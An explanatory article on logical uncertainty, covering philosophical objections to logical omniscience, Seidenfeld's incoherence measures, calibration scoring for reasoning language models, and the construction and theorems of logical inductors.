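# Uncertainty about one's own unfinished computations in reasoning AI systems

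## What it is to be uncertain about a computation

An unfinished computation is a calculation or chain of reasoning that has, or will have, a definite result that the reasoner has not yet reached. Examples include a long division that a student has half finished and a chess program's search when the program has to move before the search ends. The reasoner can still hold beliefs about the result, which can be more or less reliable. Two research traditions treat such beliefs formally. Work on logical uncertainty assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved. One of its main results is the logical inductor, a sequence of probability assignments that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit. Probabilistic numerics builds algorithms for numerical problems that return a probability distribution over the answer instead of a single estimate. The subject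 has become practically relevant with language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because a developer can ask such a model how likely it is to succeed and later check whether it did.

Suppose an engineer knows exactly what a program does. It computes the 87,653rd digit of π and prints whether that digit is odd or even, but nobody has run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a machine like this to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about an output. If the output depended on a coin toss the engineer had not seen, her uncertainty would be empirical, and she would have to look at the coin to resolve it. With the π program, she already has every fact that determines the answer and could work it out by hand, given enough time. Her uncertainty is logical, meaning that it concerns what follows from things she already knows. The Alignment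 Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, suggests also thinking of logical uncertainty as "uncertainty about computations". Most real cases mix the two kinds, since people are usually unsure both how the world is and what that implies.

### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for it

Most people would say there is about a 10% chance that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. A three-line argument shows that standard probability theory rules out this answer. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7.

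1. Suppose φ is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible state of the world, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ.
2. Whenever A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B).
3. So P(φ) is at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1.

If φ is false, the same steps for its negation give P(φ) = 0, so 10% is wrong either way. This result depends on logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner who obeys the probability axioms already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

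The usual defence of those axioms is an argument about betting that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane present it as a game in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). A bookie announces a price for each of several uncertain quantities, and a gambler then chooses how much of each to buy or sell at those prices. The prices are incoherent if some set of trades gives the gambler a profit in every possible state of the world. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are the expected values under some probability distribution. The same rules apply to a mathematical quantity such as a digit of π, which takes the same value in every state. The sixth decimal of π is 2, so any other price for it is incoherent.

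Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective probability, complained about this case in 1967, in a passage that Seidenfeld and his co-authors take as their starting point. He pointed out that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

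The problem also affects empirical science. In 1983 Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, took up an objection from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his equations of gravity on the ground that they explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The oddity could not have raised a logically omniscient reasoner's confidence in the equations, because it already had probability 1 and such a reasoner sees all the consequences of a theory as soon as the theory comes up. Garber argued that Einstein gained confidence from discovering a logical relation between the new equations and the old fact, so an account of learning from observation needs an account of learning logic as well. He also thought it absurd to judge ignorance of logical facts more harshly than ignorance of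 empirical ones. Failing to know the least prime above one million, he held, should be no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Early replies

I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace to him the idea of weakening coherence into something that a limited reasoner could satisfy. A bettor is foolish to accept a loss in every possible state of the world, and Ian Hacking replied in 1967 that the states that count are those possible for that person at that time. Pettigrew develops this idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). A world is personally possible for someone if neither experience nor reasoning has yet ruled it out, even if it is in fact contradictory. For example, a first-year logic student checking the formula ((p → q) → p) → p by truth table starts out unsure and grows more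 confident as each of the four rows comes out true. On the standard view the student is irrational until the last row, whereas on Pettigrew's view each step of reasoning rules out some personally possible worlds, just as an observation would. He requires omniscience only of ideal agents with no limits on computation or storage.

Garber keeps the requirement of coherence but changes the formal language. He treats the sentence "h entails e" as having no internal structure, like "it rained". A reasoner can then give it any probability without being exposed to a sure loss, because the formal system allows it to be either true or false. To preserve some of the sentence's meaning, he adds the rule that anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" must be certain of B. He proves that some probability function obeys this rule and still gives every such entailment sentence a probability strictly between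 0 and 1, except where a tautology would entail a contradiction. Einstein's discovery can then be treated as an ordinary update on new information. In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed restricting the rules of inference instead, so that logically equivalent sentences need not have the same probability.

These replies make it permissible to doubt a mathematical truth, but they give much less guidance on how strongly to doubt it. Garber's system allows a probability of 10% for the claim about the digit, and it also allows 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly complain that Hacking and his successors relax the axioms until a proof arrives but leave open what the probabilities should be before then. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that none of the proposals comes with a theory of decision. A puzzle from the Alignment Forum illustrates why that matters. Someone assigns probability 0.5 to the googolth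 digit of π being even and 0.5 to its being odd. One of these claims is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A reasoner who valued a bet on the digit's parity by tracing such implications would pay up to $500 million for it.

Seidenfeld and his co-authors propose a different remedy, which they develop from an example about sampling. A square inscribed in a circle covers 2/π of its area, or about 0.6366198. Suppose a statistician knows π only to 3.14159. An assistant drops 10¹⁶ random points into the circle and reports how many landed in a certain region, without saying that the region is the inscribed square. Starting from a uniform prior, the statistician becomes more than 99.9% sure that the region's share of the area lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows the region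 is the square, can translate this into near-certainty that the sixth decimal of π is 2. These probabilities are coherent only because the statistician doesn't know what the region is. A statistician who did would know that the share was the constant 2/π, and any spread of belief about a constant is incoherent.

They propose accepting the incoherence openly and measuring it. On one of their measures, the incoherence of a price p for a quantity whose true value is c is |c − p|, so giving probability 0.1 to the true claim that the sixth decimal is 2 scores 0.9. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, someone who starts from an incoherent prior and applies Bayes' rule to the sampled points will almost surely converge on the right value, while the measured incoherence shrinks to zero. Computing can therefore count as evidence, and a reasoner can be more or less wrong about mathematics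 rather than simply irrational.

### What a language model has yet to finish

A reasoning model receives a prompt x, writes a reasoning trace z (the text it produces while working towards an answer) and then gives its answer ŷ. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that "the chance of success" means different things before the model reasons and after it answers. Before reasoning, it is P(c = 1 | x), the share of successes among the responses that the model might produce to that prompt. After answering, it is P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), the probability that this particular answer is correct.

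The responses differ because a model normally draws each next fragment of text at random from a distribution. A forecast made before reasoning therefore mixes logical uncertainty with ordinary chance. The two can be separated by considering a hypothetical observer who is logically omniscient and knows every number inside the model, but cannot foresee the random draws. If the model solves a mathematics problem in 70% of its rollouts (sampled runs), the observer would put the chance of success at 0.7. If the model puts it at 0.9, the extra 0.2 comes from failing to work out what the prompt and its own internal numbers imply. Once the answer is written, no relevant random draws remain, and the observer would put the chance that it is correct at either 0 or 1. Any doubt the model still expresses about a mathematical answer is then logical uncertainty, while a question about a historical date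 would leave empirical uncertainty too. The parallel with the π program is imperfect because the engineer could read the program, whereas a language model runs on its internal numbers without having a description of them to consult.

Success is only one of the things that a model may forecast about its own unfinished run. There are four:

- whether the answer will be right, which a checker or a reference solution settles;
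- what the answer will be, right or wrong;
- how much work remains, for instance how many more steps or words the model will need;
- what it will do, for instance which of two options it will choose, or whether it will refuse a request.

Self-prediction is when a system forecasts its own later answer, choice or behaviour. A model may be good at one kind of forecast about its computation and bad at another. For example, it might correctly predict exactly which wrong answer it will give, and still be sure that the answer is right.

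### How to score a forecast

One outcome cannot refute a forecast of 0.7, so every test needs many forecasts. The basic standard is calibration, which means that claims given probability p should turn out true in about a fraction p of cases. Someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for thousands of late digits of π should be well calibrated, although an omniscient forecaster would give 0 or 1 every time. Finlay and colleagues use three common measures.

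Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n forecasts into bins of similar confidence. For each bin B it takes the gap between the share of correct answers and the average stated confidence, and it weights the gaps by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

The Brier score is the average of (p − c)², where p is the stated probability and c is the outcome, 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. The score squares the same distance from the truth that Seidenfeld and his co-authors use to measure incoherence. The squaring makes honest reporting the best strategy, because if the real chance of success is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

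AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives a confidence of 0.9 on ten of them and gets seven right, and it gives 0.6 on the other ten and gets six right. The 0.9 bin is off by 0.2 and holds half the answers, while the 0.6 bin is exact, so the ECE is 0.10. For the Brier score, the ten answers at 0.9 contribute 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50, and the ten at 0.6 contribute 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, so the score is 4.90/20 = 0.245. The 13 successes and 7 failures form 91 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and ties in 45, so counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 50.5/91, or about 0.555.

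Now replace the model's reports with a single number. It got 13 of 20 right, so let it state 0.65 every time.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten answers, 0.6 on ten | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 on all twenty | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on ten answers, 0.6 on ten | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. Finlay and colleagues warn that ECE can mislead in this way when used alone. The Brier score is also slightly misleading in this example. It is better for the constant forecast than for the original reports, because their overconfidence worsens the score more than their small amount of real information improves it. The last row keeps that information and removes the overconfidence, which gives it a better Brier score than the constant forecast.

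A further standard, the martingale property, requires one's current belief to equal one's expected later belief as the work goes on, so that revisions average to zero. The two quantities in *CALIBER* satisfy it by definition, since averaging P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ) over all the traces and answers that a prompt might produce gives P(c = 1 | x). For example, a model that starts at 0.7 may end at 0.9 in three quarters of its runs and at 0.1 in the rest, since these average to 0.7. If its later reports averaged 0.85, it either started too low or finished too high. An overseer, who decides whether to trust, check or stop the system, can detect this drift without knowing any correct answers. However, a model that reports 0.9 before and after every problem also passes the test, whatever its accuracy.

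## How a logical inductor assigns probabilities before a proof arrives

The early replies to logical omniscience left open how strongly to doubt a statement that nobody has proved. One way to narrow the choice is to assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language together and require them to fit one another. Take Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A function P that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent with these axioms if it meets two conditions:

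- P(φ) = 1 whenever the axioms prove φ;
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

In 1964 Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is a weighted average of the consistent ways to label every sentence true or false. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that a coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure only of sentences the axioms do not settle, such as the claim that the axioms themselves are consistent. The axioms settle every digit of π, so a coherent reasoner is certain of every digit.

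The same problem arises for every program that eventually stops. If a program prints 7, a step-by-step record of its run is a proof that it prints 7, so a coherent function gives that claim probability 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) concludes that coherence describes what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. It cannot represent the opinions of someone who has not yet run the program, and no algorithm can compute a coherent function.

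In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) showed that an algorithm can approximate a probability distribution over logical sentences. His distribution comes from a random process that draws sentences, short ones more often than long ones, and keeps each sentence that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ. A program can produce a series of estimates M₁(φ), M₂(φ), M₃(φ), … that converges to this probability.

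However, convergence doesn't constrain any particular estimate, so estimates can converge and still be useless while a computation is unfinished. Suppose a slow program f prints either 0 or 1 when given the input 7. The estimates could put 100% on each of "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" until the run finishes, then switch to the right answer, and still converge to a coherent function. A reasoner could even give every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards, and it would end with probability 1 on exactly the theorems.

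### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore put conditions on the estimates along the way. They consider sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that are quickly computable, meaning that some program prints them in order and reaches the nth within a time polynomial in n (such as n² or n³ steps). Writing the sentences down has to be quick, but proving them may take far longer. Let ⊥ stand for a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1. The estimates are inductively coherent if:

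1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0 as n grows.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to some value whenever the sequence is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three sentences is true (they need not prove which one).

These conditions compare the nth sentence with the nth estimate, so the reasoner has to keep up with a pattern as it unfolds. Suppose, for example, that φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n, but that the proofs grow so fast that the reasoner never catches up with them. Exactly one of φₙ, not-φₙ and ⊥ is true. Because ψₙ is equivalent to φₙ, exactly one of ψₙ, not-φₙ and ⊥ is true as well. The condition on sums then gives two lines:

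Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(not-φₙ) + Mₙ(⊥) → 1

Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(not-φₙ) + Mₙ(⊥) → 1

Subtracting one from the other gives Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ) → 0, so the two sentences end up with nearly the same probability even though the reasoner has not proved them equivalent. If every φₙ is a theorem, applying the same condition to φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ shows that Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1.

One algorithm that meets all three conditions modifies Demski's process by drawing random programs instead of random sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, also describes this change. In round n, the algorithm draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and reads the output as a list of sentences. It adds each list to a collection unless a search through proofs of limited length finds a contradiction. Mₙ(φ) is the probability that the collection will include φ. A single short program can print a family of theorems, and the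 2ⁿ draws are almost certain to include that program once n is large enough. Because the program prints only theorems, the algorithm adds its sentences once the proof search is long enough to rule out the false lists that conflict with them.

The conditions concern what is provable and how provable claims relate to one another. They do not cover a claim such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7", where the sensible estimate of 10% comes from how often 7 appears among the digits of π. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, had studied algorithms that learn such frequencies, but nobody yet knew how to combine the two approaches.

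### Beliefs as prices

Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues found one condition from which both kinds of learning follow. They picture a reasoner who revises a list of beliefs once a day while a slower process produces proofs. That process could be a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked theorems to a database. Formally, this deductive process is a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

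The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices in a stock market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so Pₙ(φ) = 0.75 means that traders can buy or sell such shares for 75 cents on day n. Each trader is a program that, on day n, must produce a strategy in time polynomial in n. A strategy is a formula that turns the prices through day n into orders to buy and sell.

The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. For example, a trader may not buy one share of φ whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sell one otherwise. This rule is needed because the prices and the traders' orders depend on each other. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, they would buy it at any lower price and sell it at 50 cents or above, so no price would balance the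 market. With continuous orders, there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell.

A trader can make money without knowing what a sentence means. One permitted strategy is to compare the price of φ with that of its double negation, "it is not the case that φ is false", and trade in proportion to the gap. If φ costs 40 cents and the double negation 55 cents, the trader buys 0.15 shares of φ and sells 0.15 shares of the double negation. The two sentences are true or false together, so the payouts cancel out and the trader keeps 2.25 cents. Such trades push the prices of related sentences toward consistency.

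On most days a trader holds shares in sentences that the deductive process has not settled, so the holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every assignment of true and false that makes all of Dₙ true and follows the rules of logical words such as "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives one plausible net worth. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths, taken over all days and all these assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

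Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the proof enters the database on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50. Its plausible net worth is −$49.50 if the sentence is false and +$49.50 if it is true, and the database does not yet exclude either case. On day 100 the trader's 100 shares are worth $1 each, so it is $50 ahead in every remaining assignment, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because it never risked more than $49.50 and its winnings grow without limit.

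A trader can profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader has bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once the database contains "φ or ψ". A trader can also exploit the market without a guaranteed gain. If the price of a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total while the number of its shares grew without limit. Because the sentence is never disproved, the trader's plausible net worth would have no upper limit. To prevent this, the market must keep the price of such a sentence from converging to zero.

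A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. Yuan describes this as a weak version of the rule against sure losses on which de Finetti based probability theory. De Finetti's gambler may know every logical fact and wins by making any sure profit. Under the new criterion, the gambler has limited time to calculate, and a finite profit does not count as a win. If the reasoner in the example had corrected the price of "1 + 1 = 2" to $1 on day 1,000, the trader's profit would have stopped at $499.50, and the market could still be a logical inductor.

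Coherence follows in the long run. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If the final prices broke a rule of coherence, a trader could wait for the relevant proof and then profit from the discrepancy every day.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues show that the criterion can be met. For every computable deductive process, they construct an algorithm whose prices no such trader exploits. They start with a market that faces only one trader, whose strategy for the day they know in advance.

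Suppose the trader trades a single sentence and orders 0.6 − p shares when the price is p. It buys below 60 cents and sells above, so the price is set at 60 cents, where it does neither. For a strategy that involves many sentences, the construction uses a rule that adds the number of shares the trader would order to each sentence's price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Because orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, and none of these can make money.

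The exact fixed point may involve numbers that a computer cannot write down, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The daily gains then add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so this trader does not exploit the market.

The algorithm next merges all the polynomial-time traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, so the algorithm handles at most n traders on day n.

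Simply adding the traders' orders together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. A subroutine therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its orders so that it cannot lose more than that. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, the algorithm includes a copy of each trader for every whole number b. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b) and adds all the weighted orders together. The copies' combined losses are at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b), which is $2, so if any single trader could win without limit, the combination could too.

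Each day the algorithm works out the strategy of a combined trader, which mixes all traders that run in polynomial time, and then finds prices at which this strategy gains almost nothing. Over all time the combined trader wins less than $1, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

The construction shows that a computer can meet the criterion, but doing so takes an enormous amount of computation. The search tries one list of prices after another and tests each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the combined trader trades in. Fifty sentences give 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than 10¹⁵. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and give no formula for it, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The inductor must also do far more computing than any trader it withstands.

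"Logical Induction" does not propose its algorithm for practical use. It compares the algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but whose basic idea, weighting many predictors by their success and simplicity, is common in machine learning. The paper suggests trying a version that needs less computation, with a small set of fast traders and approximate prices in a limited domain, but leaves open whether it would work. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The theory Savage asked for, one that takes account of the time and effort of thinking, is therefore still missing.

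### Forecasting a program that is too slow to run

Suppose a program called prg takes a whole number as input and always prints 0, 1 or 2. Its running time grows very fast with the input, and there is no general proof from the axioms that its output is always one of these three. Let Sₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each Sₙ is a theorem, because one can prove it by running the program on n. Writing Sₙ down is quick because it doesn't require running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues' provability induction theorem applies to all sequences of this kind. If a polynomial-time program can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and all of them are theorems, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, tends to 1.

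The argument again uses a trader, which waits until the price of the day's sentence is below 95 cents, buys one share, and holds it until the deductive process confirms the sentence. It earns at least 5 cents, then starts again. It never has more than $1 at risk. If Pₙ(Sₙ) fell below 95 cents for infinitely many n, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The same argument works for any other margin, so the price must approach $1.

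A logical inductor can be far ahead of deduction. Suppose the deductive process needs 10ⁿ days to evaluate prg(n). An inductor that has learned the pattern gives S₂₀ a high probability by day 20, although the evaluation will not finish until day 10²⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

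A logical inductor can be nearly certain of Sₙ, the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2, and still be undecided about which it is. A related theorem guarantees that Pₙ(prg(n) = 0) + Pₙ(prg(n) = 1) + Pₙ(prg(n) = 2) tends to 1, as inductive coherence requires. Other quickly detectable patterns help divide the probability among the three outputs. For instance, if prg(n) is always 0 when a second program reports an error, the inductor learns to price "prg(n) = 0" at least as high as "the second program reports an error".

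Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply the idea to whether programs stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. However, if a polynomial-time method lists programs that all stop, an inductor comes to expect each of them to stop, even when running it would take far too long. The guarantee is weaker for a list of programs that never stop. For any computable rule that sets a time limit for each n, the inductor's probability that the nth program will stop within its limit tends to 0 as n grows, but the inductor may still assign some probability to the program stopping later.

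These results concern families of sentences, but mathematicians are often interested in a single sentence. In the discussion below Yuan's article, David Corfield, who has written on the philosophy of mathematics, objected that the theory does little to explain why a mathematician finds a particular conjecture plausible. Such judgements often rest on analogies between fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the developers of logical induction, replied that an inductor would learn an analogy if a fast program could list pairs of matching statements from the two fields. He added that if human intuition works by some procedure that a polynomial-time program could imitate, then a trader could bet on its judgements and force the prices to be at least as accurate. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of such lists, though he thought the result still offered some insight into how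 to detect them, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. His argument shows that an inductor would eventually learn from any reliable source of fast intuition, but it doesn't establish how accurate the inductor's probability for a particular conjecture is today.

### Digits that nobody can predict

Provability induction doesn't help with sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7", because some are true and others false. Known methods can calculate the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader could work it out by day n. If the sentences took the digits in order, a logical inductor would therefore have to learn the right answers. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. The sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7" is short, but nobody knows a feasible way to check it for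 any but the smallest n.

"Logical Induction" defines when a sequence of logical sentences looks random to a given reasoner. The definition considers rules that pick infinitely many of the sentences, or give each one a weight between 0 and 1. A rule must be quick to compute and may use the market's prices, as long as it depends on them continuously. For example, it might pick every third sentence, or give more weight to those with a high price. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such rule, the share of true sentences among those it picks tends to p. This means that no such rule can find a subset that is true more often than the rest.

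If each sentence in such a sequence is provable or refutable, and a polynomial-time program can list the sentences, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. For the digits, p is 10%. Suppose an inductor kept pricing these sentences below 8 cents. A trader could buy whenever that happened. Its purchases would be one way of picking out sentences, so about one in ten would turn out true, and it would pay at most 8 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average. Holding at most one unsettled share at a time would limit its risk, and its profits would grow without bound. If the prices stayed above 12 cents, a trader could sell instead.

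The 10% estimate is temporary, because the probability goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles the digit. Until then, the estimate depends on what efficient methods can detect. If a fast test showed that certain positions were more likely to hold a 7, the sequence would no longer be pseudorandom and traders would bet accordingly.

The theorem also assumes that the digits are hard to predict, which nobody has shown. When Yuan wrote in 2016, mathematicians had not even proved that each digit makes up a tenth of π's decimal expansion in the long run. He gives another example in which the right frequency changes from case to case. Before any divisors have been tried, a reasonable probability that a very large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for N near 10¹⁰⁰. A more general form of the theorem covers such varying frequencies, provided that a fast program can compute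 them and no efficient method does better on the same sentences.

### How long the learning takes

Garrabrant and colleagues describe these results by saying that an inductor assigns the right probabilities "in a timely manner". This means that for every margin ε > 0, there is a day N such that on every later day n, the inductor's probability for the nth sentence, Pₙ(φₙ), differs from the right probability pₙ by less than ε. This holds however long a proof of the sentence would take.

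Although provability induction matches the nth sentence with the nth day, the inductor can learn theorems faster than one a day. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, another fast program can list two of them per day. Provability induction also applies to the faster list, so the inductor eventually learns to assign high probability to two new theorems a day, or to n² of them by day n. The same argument works for any fixed polynomial speed.

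But the definition sets no upper limit on N. An inductor might start to recognise the pattern in prg after a week or after 10¹⁰⁰ days, and either would count as timely. The theorems also do not guarantee a good probability for any particular sentence, such as S₂₀, on any particular day.

A better proof could not remove this problem entirely, because no program can compute, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a waiting time after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. With such a program, one could find out whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first search is for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a day after the waiting time on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds.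 Together, the searches would decide which sentences are theorems, which no algorithm can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

This result does not rule out useful bounds for a narrower class of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how much computing an inductor does each day and how fast its prices converge, but they leave measuring it to later work.

Meeting the criterion also does not depend on a reasoner's probabilities over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if all its probabilities on day 23 are set to 0, because one bad day gives traders only a finite profit. The same is true if its probabilities on each of the first billion days are replaced with nonsense, so no finite record of forecasts, however good or bad, can establish whether a reasoner meets the criterion.

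## What has been proved about calibration and self-knowledge

A logical inductor eventually gives theorems probabilities near 1, but someone relying on its forecasts would also want it to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the many claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. It also matters whether it knows what it believes now and can foresee what it will believe later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have, including calibration, self-knowledge and trust in its own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues built only two of these into the design of logical inductors: a computer can calculate the probabilities, and no efficient bettor can exploit them. The other ten follow from these two, although calibration follows only in a weak form because claims can be correlated.

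### Claims that are true or false together

"Logical Induction" gives an example in which a reasoner makes the best forecasts it can and still has a very poor record. The claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every claim in a block is equivalent to the same statement, that a particular digit of π is even. The Ackermann function gives the positions of these digits, which are so remote that the reasoner can't feasibly compute the later ones. It should therefore assign each claim a probability of 50%.

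The reasoner forecasts 50% for every claim, and 50% is the right forecast each time, but the running frequency of truth can still be far from 50%. If the fourth block is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 claims are true, so the frequency is at least 90% whatever happened in the first three blocks. If the fifth block is then false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 claims are true, which is just under 10%.

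The running frequency passes through 50% only briefly during the fifth block. If T of the claims up to the end of the fourth block were true, the frequency falls from 60% to 40% between about claim T/0.6 and claim T/0.4. T is at most 1,111, so this takes fewer than 930 of the block's 10,000 claims. If the fifth block's claims had been true, like the fourth's, the frequency would have stayed at 90% or above throughout. An observer who looked at the record on a random day would almost always conclude that the reasoner was badly calibrated.

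One could try to correct for the correlation by checking the reasoner's probability for each claim given the answers to all earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because people usually want a claim's unconditional probability. The first n − 1 claims have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible patterns of answers, so calculating the unconditional probability of the nth claim from the conditional ones would add up a huge number of small errors.

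They prove instead that a logical inductor's prices for these claims tend to 50 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits. The proof needs a looser definition of a random-looking sequence than the one used for single digits of π. The original definition requires the claims picked out by every efficient rule to be true with the same long-run frequency, and the claims in this example have no long-run frequency of truth. The looser definition applies this requirement only to patient rules, which put a limited total weight on the claims that come up during any one waiting period. If the waiting period is long enough to cover a large block, a patient rule cannot give full weight to every claim in the block, so it cannot count one digit thousands of times.

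### Calibration and bias in the long run

The calibration theorems apply to a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a fast program can list, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. To test the inductor's forecasts near 80%, take a range of prices from a to b, such as 0.79 to 0.81. Give each sentence a weight wᵢ of 1 if its price on day i is well inside the range and 0 if it is outside, with a smooth slope near the edges. The share of true claims among those forecasts is then

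Sₙ = Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from day 1 to day n. Suppose the inductor keeps making forecasts in this range, so that the total weight grows without limit. By the recurring calibration theorem, if Sₙ converges, its limit lies between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still returns again and again to the neighbourhood of some value in that range. The block example falls under the weaker half of the theorem. Its frequency of truth swings between about 90% and 10% forever, and it counts as calibrated because it keeps crossing 50%.

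A reasoner can also fake calibration. Suppose it has priced 100 claims at 80 cents and only 70 were true. If it then prices 50 obvious truths at 80 cents as well, 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80%. To rule out this trick, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result about bias, the average amount by which prices exceed the truth:

Bₙ = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Here the weights can come from any fast rule that depends continuously on the prices, as long as the weights sum to infinity. The recurring unbiasedness theorem guarantees that Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often and that, if it converges, it converges to 0. A reasoner that kept underpricing obvious truths forever would fail this test, because a rule that picked out only those sentences would give a constant bias of −0.2.

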